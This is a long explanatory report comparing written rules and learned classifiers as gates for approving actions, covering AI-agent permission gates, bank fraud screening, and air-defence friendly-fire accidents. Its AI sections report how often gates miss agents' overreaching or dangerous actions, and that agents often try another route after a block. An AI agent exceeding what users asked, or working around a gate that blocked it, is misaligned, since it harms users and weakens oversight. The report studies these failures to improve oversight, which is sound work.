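The last column is lower than you would expect from the recall figures because a single action can break several rules, and one correct flag is enough to draw attention to the action.

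One-sentence rules interrupt so much harmless work because a gate checks many of them at once. If each of 23 rules wrongly fires on 1% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, about 21% of harmless actions will trigger at least one rule. Rules that look accurate individually can therefore interrupt users so often that they start approving everything.

Examples raised recall for all 23 models in this comparison and reduced false positives for 21 of them, but the weakest model still detected only 70% of hazards. The strongest models did just as well when the examples described operations in general terms without naming any command, and three of them did about as well when the same boundaries appeared as ordinary paragraphs. The benefit evidently came from stating clearly where each rule stops applying. In Kaplow's terms, the examples make a rule read by a model less like a standard,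 because they settle more of its content in advance.

Part of the gain may come from the labelling. Two language models labelled the cases using a detailed rulebook, which the writers of the examples also had. When a model with only the one-sentence version disagreed with a label, it may have been applying a narrower but defensible reading. In 16 scenarios written later, Jev's recall still rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and needless interruptions fell from 15 of 60 harmless actions to 4. All the cases were synthetic, and Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells the gate.

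The effect of a rule read by a model can also change when nobody has edited the rule. Beno sent identical requests to two of the models two weeks apart, and their recall shifted by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, asked for one version of a model and received another in 50 of 112 batches. Yang also found that a model recorded under a single version number wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in another, after changes in how the cases reached it. An auditor therefore needs a record of both the rule's text and the model that actually read it.

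### Rules that users write for themselves

Most people who use agents for email, travel or shopping lack the resources a company has to write 28 careful rules. Yan tested whether setting a few rules of their own would protect them better. The independently funded study had 113 participants, none with a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

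One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked |
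|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| Model decides what to ask about | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| Rules set by the user | 35 | 40% | 67% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (interval 8 to 32). It blocked 14.5 points less than the model's group, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

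This is because the rules rarely settled anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. The rules that did settle the matter in advance blocked 31 overreaching actions and allowed 15. In this script, every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have been the perfect rule for that category, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants had no way of knowing that all of those actions would be overreach, and across all categories, "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

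The model in the second group made no overreach errors, because it referred all seven actions to the participant. Nearly half of those actions still went ahead. When a gate refers hard cases to a person, its decisions on them can be no better than that person's answers. Auto mode partly avoids this weakness by first sending blocked actions back to the agent.

The actions were mostly mild, such as buying a 12-dollar insurance policy, and some participants may have approved them because they liked the idea. The most clearly irreversible action was permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Of those asked, between 35% and 36% approved it in the first two groups and 59% in the third. In the third group, however, only people who had chosen "ask" for deletions saw the request, so the figures do not show that writing rules makes people more permissive. Yan also recruited extra participants for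 the third group after random assignment had ended, though the main result was similar without them.

A short list of plain categories needs a way to sort actions into them. The study used a fixed sorting that Yan had checked, but Yan also built a version in which a language model sorts an agent's tools. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and mistakenly stopped 4% of the others.

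### Rules, a model, or both

A few studies have run written rules and a language model on the same cases. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested gates on 549 shell commands, 220 of them dangerous. Their written rules score a command by its structure, what it does, which files it touches and whether it matches a known dangerous pattern. The gate allows commands with low total scores and blocks those with high ones. A language model can be switched on to review some of the commands in between, which the rules alone would block.

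Yang used 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. The hand-written rules came from the current rule set of AgentTrust, which checks agent actions against 174 text patterns.

*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) used 166 synthetic records of new employees, 43 of whom needed a person's approval before receiving sensitive access. The rules set a minimum level of caution, which the model could raise but not lower.

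| Study | Missed by rules alone | Missed by a model alone | Missed by the combination | What the combination does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 24% | 33% | 24% | The model can only release what the rules would block |
| Yang | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.3% | Either one can block |
| Pacella and colleagues | 0% | 100% or 0%, depending on the model | 0% | The model cannot go below the rules' minimum |

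Adding the model in *CARE* could only reduce needless blocks. These fell from six of the 329 safe commands to three, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The model alone blocked 37 safe commands. In Yang's arrangement, a dangerous action had to get past both parts, so far fewer were missed, but the needless blocks from each part added up.

Yang's result is the best evidence so far that written rules and models make different mistakes. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.4% of actions, almost exactly the observed rate. Two language models that each missed 10.5% of actions both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times what independence would predict. Pairing models from different companies brought no clear improvement. Yang notes that the data showed no link between the errors of rules and models but do not establish that those errors are independent.

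The study also shows that a gate's individual score can be misleading. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing, the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed fell by a fifth. But when combined with three language models, the enlarged rule set caught no more dangerous actions than the original had, because the models already caught nearly all the additional cases. A team that maintains a hybrid gate would do better to write rules for the actions its model misses than for those its existing rules miss.

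Written rules do well where someone has kept them up to date. AgentTrust's rules missed about 6% on the two sets of cases that its developers had used to tune or patch them. On a third AgentTrust set, mostly about cloud systems, they missed 46 of 87, or 53%. Every gate did badly on risky code collected by another team. The rules missed 77% of those cases, and the models missed between 60% and 73%.

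*CARE*'s test also favoured its own rules, because most of the dangerous commands came from tests organised around a public catalogue of attack techniques, and most of the pattern rules came from the same catalogue. Detection still depended heavily on the quality of the rules. A simple list of 22 text patterns caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, while the full set of rules caught 76%. When Liu and colleagues removed the part that identifies what a command does, detection fell to 42%. Written rules can range from a short blocklist to a sizeable piece of engineering, so a model that outperforms a blocklist may still do worse than a more developed set of rules.

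The rules in the third study were bound to score perfectly, as Pacella and colleagues warn, because the same policy supplied both the rules and the right answers. Neither model had seen the policy. One rated all 43 sensitive cases as needing extra care but never as needing a person's approval, and still scored 74% for accuracy because most employees needed no approval. The other requested approval for all 43 and for about ten cases that didn't need it.

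*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with a model's judgment on a lower-stakes task, sorting a support chatbot's failures by cause. A tree of written rules agreed with experts on 64% of 45 test cases. The model alone and the model combined with the rules each agreed on 71%, or about three more cases.

### Turning a policy into exact rules

Organisations often already have a written policy, and a program may be able to enforce it exactly without a model reading it each time. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate customer-service policies into fixed rules, which ordinary code then applied to each action. Yu later used this type of gate to train an agent. All three work for Corners, the company that developed the system.

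In simulated airline conversations, a permission gate cut the share of an agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a retail test, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. With the gate, the agent made far fewer changes in the airline test, 116 instead of 353, but completed at least as many tasks. A gate in which a model read the whole conversation before each change lengthened the simulations by 74%, while the exact rules took microseconds.

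The translation was much less reliable than the enforcement. Only 10 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline remained after checking, and only 5 of the 53 for the shop. One clause required the agent to authenticate a customer before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. Another rule would have required the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status.

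Simple checks against the list of available tools caught these faults. Other faults appeared only when Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations through the rules. In the replay, one rule for a practice task refused 96% of the relevant actions in conversations that had ended successfully. Nobody would have seen that by reading the rule. The replay needed no new test cases and no model.

Exact rules also partly solve the problem of consent. Code can apply the banking rule against paying unknown recipients without interpreting what the user meant. This gives certainty about consent, but the rule also blocks payment of a legitimate bill if the account number appears only in the bill itself.

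A gate may need very few hand-written rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested four on the airline tasks, and most of the improvement in task success came from one rule about which bookings customers may cancel.

### Comparisons still to be made

No published study has tested auto mode and a well-maintained set of written rules on the same real actions. Anthropic compared its classifier with inattentive people and with no gate. Yang and Liu and colleagues tested substantial rules, but they used collected or invented cases and compared the rules with general-purpose models given short instructions. Beno varied the wording of rules, but a model interpreted all of them.

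Anthropic has the real traffic such a test would need, but 52 overreaching actions are too few. To distinguish a 17% miss rate from a 10% one, researchers would need roughly 370 such actions per gate, or somewhat fewer if both gates judged the same actions. The people maintaining the rules would also need to know the systems involved, as AgentTrust's maintainers did for its older cases, and must not have seen the test actions.

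Such a test would still measure errors rather than losses. Agents often try another route after a block, so stopping a command does not always prevent the harm. Companies could measure losses by randomly assigning teams to different gates and recording how much data they lost and how much work they finished, but none has published such a trial.

AgentTrust's rules missed half the dangerous actions in a field they did not yet cover, and adding new rules removed many of those misses. No one has measured how much work it takes to keep adding rules as agents gain new tools, or how that compares with the work of checking a model each time its supplier changes it.

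## Operating records from payment fraud blocking

Banks have run automatic fraud checks on payments since the late 1990s, so they have far more experience using gates daily than the makers of AI agents do. For a bank, a wrongful action is releasing money to a thief, and a missed action is blocking an honest payment. Banks' records cover millions of real thefts, but they contain much more information about the frauds that got through than about the honest payments that banks blocked.

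### How a bank screens a payment

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) describes how fraud systems give a shop's card terminal an answer within milliseconds. The earliest systems relied on written rules, such as checking whether the amount was above a limit or the purchase was in a foreign country. Later systems also counted recent activity, such as purchases on the same day, since a thief may spend quickly before the owner notices. Most companies now start with a classifier's risk score and combine it with rules written by experts. Analysts at a 24-hour control centre then examine the resulting alerts.

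Suppose a bank declines any payment with a fraud score above 0.9. A written rule can override that decision in either direction. One rule might block every transfer to an account with known links to a scam, even at a score of 0.2, and another might let a customer's regular rent payment through at 0.95.

Banks can respond to a suspicious payment in several ways, and some are easier to undo than others:

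| Action | How the bank can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a card | Approve a second attempt | A lost sale |
| Delaying a transfer | Release the money | Late wages or a disrupted property purchase |
| Freezing or closing an account | Reopen it | Harm from a period without banking |
| Reporting a customer to the authorities | Send a correction | A suspicion that officials have already read |
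| Releasing an instant payment to a thief | Ask the receiving bank to return the money | Loss of most of the money |

The last row matters most in authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money, for example by posing as the police. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund. Letting a payment through is therefore usually the irreversible step. This favours stopping doubtful payments, as long as the bank can quickly clear the legitimate ones.

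### A learned score at BBVA

Wedge and colleagues tested a new classifier on records from BBVA, a large Spanish bank. A program generated 236 values for each card payment, including details of the purchase and the card's history, such as its average payment and the number of countries where the owner had used it. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, learned to identify fraudulent payments from these values.

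On 1.85 million test payments, the new classifier raised 133,254 false alarms, 54% fewer than the 289,124 raised by the bank's existing system. Both caught about 89% of the frauds. But the existing system also used a learned score, so the test did not compare learning with written rules. Much of the improvement came from the card histories, and a written rule could also use a card's average payment. With the threshold set only to catch 89% of frauds, the random forest raised 162,302 false alarms without the histories and 53,592 with them.

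The version with 53,592 false alarms missed only about 500 more frauds than the existing system, but the frauds it missed included much larger ones. Its total estimated cost was €678,000, against €445,000 for the existing system. The researchers then multiplied each score by the payment amount before applying a threshold, which raised false alarms to 133,254 but cut the total cost to €255,000.

The researchers counted only the bank's costs. They assumed that half of the wrongly declined purchases would never go through on the bank's card, losing it a 1.75% fee on each. Wrongly declining a €100 purchase would therefore cost the bank 88 cents on average, while approving a €100 fraud would cost it €100. At that ratio, the bank should approve a payment only if it is at least 99.1% likely to be genuine. Shops and customers also lose from a wrongful decline, so counting their losses would lower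 the threshold.

It is also hard to tell from the test how many flags would be right in daily use. Every test payment came from a card with at least one known fraud, so about 2.3% of the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% in the bank's full records. About 22% of the new classifier's flags were right in the test. If it wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate payments across all cards, as it did in the test, only about one flag in 600 would be right. The classifier might make fewer errors on cards with no known fraud, but Wedge and colleagues had not yet tried it on live payments.

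### Payments that nobody labels correctly

More recent figures cover whole countries but contain less information about errors. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud (payments made without the account holder's permission) in 2025, or 70p of every £1 criminals attempted to steal this way. Another £703 million got through. Criminals also took £576 million through APP scams, which the 70p figure excludes.

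Victims usually report fraud that gets through, but a blocked payment leaves no loss to report, so someone has to judge whether it was fraud. An honest customer whose payment is blocked may just use another card, and the bank may never learn of its mistake. Suppose a bank blocks £100 million of payments, of which £60 million are fraudulent, and lets £30 million of fraud through. It has stopped two-thirds of the attempted fraud, but if it counts everything it blocked as fraud, it will calculate 77%. If it then blocks another £100 million of honest payments, its calculated rate rises to 87%, although it has stopped no more fraud. The industry's 70p figure would also be too high if banks counted some honest payments as prevented fraud.

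Better figures on honest payments are hard to find. Payment firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable data on false alarms, the share of payments they held, or the number of honest payments they delayed. A bank could learn more by releasing a random sample of the payments it flags, but it would knowingly let some thefts through. It can instead ask customers whether a payment is genuine, but a victim who trusts the criminal may insist that it is.

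These missing figures matter because fraud is rare. Frontier Economics estimates that, after the UK introduced new refund rules in 2024, people lost £116 to APP scams for every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system. If a gate caught 90% of that money and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would stop about £104 of fraud and £10,000 of legitimate payments per £1 million, so only about 1% of the money it stopped would be fraud.

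Labels for the payments that banks let through often arrive late. Frontier Economics cites data on 594 investment scams suggesting that victims take as long as 18 months, on average, to report them. Across all APP scams, victims reported about 80% of the value they eventually reported within the first six months. A classifier trained on six-month-old payments would therefore treat about a fifth of the eventually reported fraud, by value, as honest. Some frauds never get a label, because only about half of scam victims ask for their money back. At BBVA, researchers could not match 9% of card fraud reports to a payment.

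Banks also disagree about what counts as a scam. If a builder takes a deposit and does poor work, the case could be fraud or an ordinary dispute with a real business. Some firms rejected 20% of claims by value as ordinary disputes, while others rejected 2% or less. Differences in how firms record claims may explain part of this gap, but two banks could still label the same kind of payment differently when training their classifiers.

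Late labels can reverse a trend. UK Finance reports that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, while Frontier Economics found that they were about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, and Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim paid. Many investment scams in the 2025 claims probably took place earlier. This does not explain the whole difference, because UK Finance's total without investment scams was almost unchanged, at about £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025. Frontier Economics also left out payments abroad, on which losses rose by about £44 million between 2023 and 2025.

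Old records also predate criminals' response to a new check. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that after a change "the fraudsters are there within a couple of days". Replaying stored payments through the new check therefore cannot reveal that response.

### Why banks keep written rules

If criminals adapt in days and labels take months to arrive, a classifier can be slow to learn about a new scam. Analysts who recognise the pattern after a few cases can write a rule against it the same day, though the rule may be crude. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had resisted placing "blunt restrictions" on particular kinds of payment, but eventually limited the value of transfers abroad and to cryptocurrency businesses because the risks kept growing. Such limits also stop honest customers from making large transfers.

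Other firms moved in the opposite direction, from simple limits on amount to data analysis that considers the type of scam and the customer's circumstances. A criminal can get around a fixed limit by telling the victim to send several smaller payments. Frontier Economics found some evidence that the number of payments per scam had increased, but did not establish that limits were the cause.

Decisions based on written rules are also easier to explain. A bank can tell a customer that it stopped a transfer because the receiving account appeared in earlier scam reports, and the customer can dispute that. When a classifier flags a payment, staff can look for reasons afterward, but the reasons they find may not be why the payment received a high fraud score.

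The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) tells firms to record their grounds for suspicion whenever they use a new power to delay payments. The grounds need not come from written rules, and the regulator accepts that firms will use automated risk assessments. It says firms should calibrate these tools to catch fraud while disrupting honest payments as little as possible.

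### The power to delay a payment

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) gives UK banks more time to decide whether to make a suspicious payment. A bank may hold a transfer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after the order and decide by the end of the fourth. For a payment ordered on a Monday, those deadlines are Tuesday and Friday if there are no public holidays. The bank may use the time only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, and it must not hold the payment longer than necessary.

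The law applies to transfers in pounds within the UK, but not to card payments that the shop initiates. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it by the end of the next business day, unless doing so would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest and charges caused by the delay, even if it eventually refuses the payment. The Financial Conduct Authority interprets this duty narrowly, so a customer who misses a good investment because of a delay cannot claim the lost profit under it.

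Delaying a payment has the option value described earlier. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* says the extra time, up to 72 hours, will also help banks "break the spell" a criminal has over a victim. If a bank refuses a payment without persuading the customer that it is fraudulent, the customer may send the money through another bank.

The regulator's draft guidance on what "reasonable grounds" meant listed risk factors and types of fraud. Most of the respondents who commented on the list wanted to change or remove it, saying it would soon be out of date and might encourage banks to delay any payment that matched an item. Others wanted to keep it because they worried about delays to honest payments. The regulator removed the list and asked banks to use judgment. Under the final guidance, suspicion needs an objective basis in fact, and an unusual payment is not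 necessarily suspicious. A classifier that detects only departures from a customer's habits would therefore give the bank a reason to ask questions but not, by itself, grounds for a delay.

The regulator also expects banks to record how long each delay lasted and whether the payment went through. Those records could provide some of the missing evidence on false alarms, although a completed payment may still turn out to be a scam. Some respondents asked the regulator to collect figures on correct and mistaken delays. The regulator planned to gather data through ordinary supervision first and then consult on permanent reporting.

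Most of the evidence on delays so far comes from what firms and customers say. Firms told Frontier Economics that they were pausing more payments and asking more questions. One said it had held more payments at first but now resolved them faster and stopped fewer legitimate ones. The ombudsman for financial firms reported relatively few complaints about delays. Businesses may suffer more than individuals, because a delayed payment can hold up wages or supplies.

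### Refunds and the cost of a mistake

On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the power to delay began, the UK also made refunds compulsory for most victims of domestic APP scams. The bank that sent the money and the one that received it each pay half the refund, which is capped at £85,000 per claim. They may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, but they can do neither if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the loss.

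This policy changed the relative costs of the errors a bank weighs when setting its threshold for blocking payments, but it did not make any gate more accurate. Before it, a bank that rarely refunded customers lost little when it released money to a thief. Firms outside an earlier voluntary refund scheme had refunded only 16% of losses, and this rose to 35% after the change. One such firm told Frontier Economics that the policy was the main reason it had invested in new classifiers, new written rules and a system for holding risky payments. Its losses were about half its forecast, but it made these changes together, so it is unclear which of them worked.

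Across the country, the 21% fall in domestic scams was worth about £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This difference is consistent with the new costs making firms act, but firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway. The policy applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and the power to delay payments began too soon afterwards to separate the two effects.

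Criminals may also have switched to scams involving payments abroad, which the refund policy does not cover. Annual losses from personal accounts to these scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that increase had moved from domestic scams, the policy's remaining benefit would be £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million that firms spent on prevention and administration. Frontier Economics could not measure how much fraud had moved, but it still considers the policy worthwhile, partly because domestic fraud would probably have grown without it.

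Refunds have made scams less costly for victims. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, but this counts only claims that firms judged eligible. A refund moves the loss to the banks but does not undo all the other harm. In a survey of victims that Frontier Economics analysed, only 15% reported no long-term effect, and 49% said they trusted other people less.

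Firms also applied the same written exception for careless customers very differently. One firm rejected 28% of claims by value on this ground, while most larger firms rejected less than 1% or none.

### Frozen and closed accounts

Because receiving banks now pay half of each refund, they have more reason to act against accounts that criminals may be using to move stolen money. Some firms have frozen or closed suspicious accounts, and some use classifiers to screen new customers. Mistakes in these decisions can harm customers much more than a declined purchase. A consumer organisation told Frontier Economics about a scam victim with limited mobility who relied heavily on online banking and suffered when a bank restricted access to the account.

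Frontier Economics concluded that the risk of honest people losing access to banking was limited. It based this largely on statements from several bigger firms that they expected no significant effect. Honest customers who lost their accounts could better report the harm, but the evaluation did not count them. A stronger test would have independent reviewers examine a random sample of closures and decide how many of the customers had done nothing wrong.

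Money-laundering law can make such errors harder to correct. A bank that suspects an account holds criminal money may have to report it to the authorities, and the law may forbid it to tell the customer. The bank then cannot ask about the invoice or family connection that might clear up the suspicion. The Financial Conduct Authority says that banks must assess separately whether to delay a payment and whether to make such a report, so a score high enough to justify a short delay does not automatically justify a report.

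## Accident investigations: air defence and sentry guns

Most of the public evidence about the rules automatic weapons follow comes from investigations of cases in which a weapon hit the wrong target. These weapons seldom fire outside tests and training, and armed forces keep much of what they learn secret, so there is no public equivalent of a bank's payment records.

### How automatic air defence decides

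A missile skimming the sea may leave a warship's crew a minute or less to react. Many ships therefore carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find a target and fire without human approval. Its radar tracks nearby objects, and its computer works out their speed and course. In outline, the computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits that people have set. In automatic mode, the gun fires at any object that passes every test.

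None of these tests distinguishes friend from enemy. In 1991, the Phalanx on the US frigate Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US aircraft that was towing a practice target. The ship's crew had meant to hit the target, but the gun locked on to the aircraft. Both airmen ejected safely.

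Larger ship systems, such as the US Navy's Aegis, use more elaborate conditions that sailors call doctrine. A crew might set the system to fire at any unidentified object that is below 1,000 feet, faster than 500 knots, within 15 miles and heading for the ship. Another condition might only raise an alert. Crews can switch these conditions on and off, using strict ones near a busy airport and looser ones when they expect an attack. This lets them adjust the rule to the local base rate, provided someone notices when it has changed.

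Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, does a similar job on land. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers much lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly, so there were far more opportunities for error with the same logic.

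When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still came away confident in the system, and afterwards reduced the training and experience of its crews.

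### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's main job was to protect troops from ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot's computer recognised these missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should answer that signal automatically. As the Tornado began its descent, its path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and its IFF did not answer. The crew saw the symbol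 for a missile coming straight at them and fired.

The inquiry named eight contributory factors:

| Factor | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were "very broad"; they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified |
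| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had practised little on false alarms |
| Missing communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery could use the encrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used |
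| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen did not know about |
| Flight routes | Planners had not taken the position and reach of the Patriot batteries into account |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without a working IFF was misleading |

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US investigators found no negligence by the battery's crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures.

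The gate had also followed its rule, like the ICD that gave a woman six needless shocks. The fault was that the rule treated a missing reply as a strong sign of an enemy, which it is only if friendly equipment nearly always works. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in Iraq and poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

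Waiting might have saved the aircraft, because Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed, according to the British inquiry. The inquiry put the time available for the decision at about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the episode. With a minute, the crew could have questioned the classification, but in 10 seconds they could have done little more than accept it.

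### The F/A-18

Hawley explains that after the Tornado's loss, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This safeguard was supposed to give people a second look at each target.

On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier.

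The safeguard consisted of two settings, each easy to understand. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what would happen when the launchers became ready. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and made with hindsight.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement may have added little confirmation, because the same interference could have misled both batteries, and the command centre relied on the batteries' reports. The official summary did not explain the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

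Hawley's 2007 account and the Defense Science Board describe the error as a misclassification of the aircraft. His later account describes a false track, which suggests a different remedy, because better aircraft recognition helps only if the track comes from a real aircraft. A report in the AI Incident Database supports the idea that false tracks were a wider problem. It quotes a journalist with a Patriot battery who saw operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. It also describes a US F-16 pilot who learned that a radar had targeted his aircraft, assumed the radar was hostile and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery.

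The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. The order removed nearly all risk of firing wrongly, but the batteries would probably have failed to stop any real missile. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so this weakness was never exposed.

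### How often the rules were right

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of them destroyed friendly aircraft. Hawley calls this 18% rate unacceptable. With so few engagements, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52% (95% interval). The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot crews held their fire against six more missiles because of where the missiles were going to land.

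Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000. The board reckoned that the some 60 batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Friendly sorties outnumbered ballistic missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very reliable rule was likely to make some mistakes.

Neither figure is the error rate of the rule that led to the Tornado's loss. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many other friendly aircraft met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, how many of those Patriot reclassified before anyone fired, and how many real anti-radiation missiles it recognised. All nine successes were against ballistic missiles, so the public record of the anti-radiation rule in that war is one mistaken shot. The accident reports give good grounds for thinking that the criteria were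 too broad, but they leave out uneventful flights and do not show how many real missiles tighter criteria would have missed.

The missing numbers could change whether the rule seems reasonable. If IFF failed on 1% of the 41,000 sorties, and 1% of those aircraft at some point flew towards a battery on a missile-like path, about four friendly aircraft would meet the criteria. If the enemy fired one anti-radiation missile, only one in five objects classified as missiles would be a missile. Firing would then make sense only if failing to stop a missile were at least four times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the enemy fired 40 such missiles, about 91% of the classifications would be right, and firing would make sense even if shooting down a friendly aircraft were nearly ten times as bad as failing to stop a missile. Criteria that suit a war in which the enemy fires many anti-radiation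 missiles can therefore be reckless in a war with few.

### Would a learned classifier have helped?

A classifier might have detected differences between a descending jet and a missile that the written criteria ignored, such as the strength of the radar echo or small changes in speed. To learn them, it would have needed examples of friendly aircraft that resembled missiles, and tens of thousands of ordinary flights would supply very few. On the assumptions above, the whole invasion produced about four, and one real case became known only because Patriot destroyed the aircraft.

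Training on ordinary flights could have made the problem worse. When IFF works, a reply separates friends from enemies almost perfectly, so a classifier would probably learn to rely on it heavily. It would then have failed in the same situation as the written rule, when a friendly aircraft did not reply, and nobody could have found the weakness by reading the classifier. The blood-pressure index used in surgery may have used current pressure as a similar shortcut.

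Engineers already use simulations for aircraft collision avoidance, and they could fill the gap by simulating thousands of aircraft with failed IFF descending towards airfields near Patriot batteries. But someone would first have to think of that combination, and anyone who had thought of it could also have changed the written criteria or the flight routes. By the rule of three, a test on real flights would need about 123,000 flights without an error to show that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one friendly flight in 41,000, and those flights would have to include IFF failures as often as they happen in war.

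The case for a classifier is a little stronger for the F/A-18. If the Army had recorded enough false tracks caused by interference, a model might have learned to recognise them. A hand-written rule could also have helped. Engineers could in principle have programmed the interceptor to abandon its attack if the object it found was moving too slowly to be a ballistic missile.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified targets. Developers kept looking for technical remedies, including greater use of artificial intelligence, but the equipment and crew together remained unreliable. The crews' training and procedures did not include information about the weakness. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment.

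The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but operators can use it only if they know when to doubt the system. Hawley argued in 2017 that people are very poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. People who approve an AI agent's requests by habit have the same difficulty, but air-defence crews have only seconds to decide. When the Army later tested new software and a new command post intended to correct the faults of 2003, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still too frequent.

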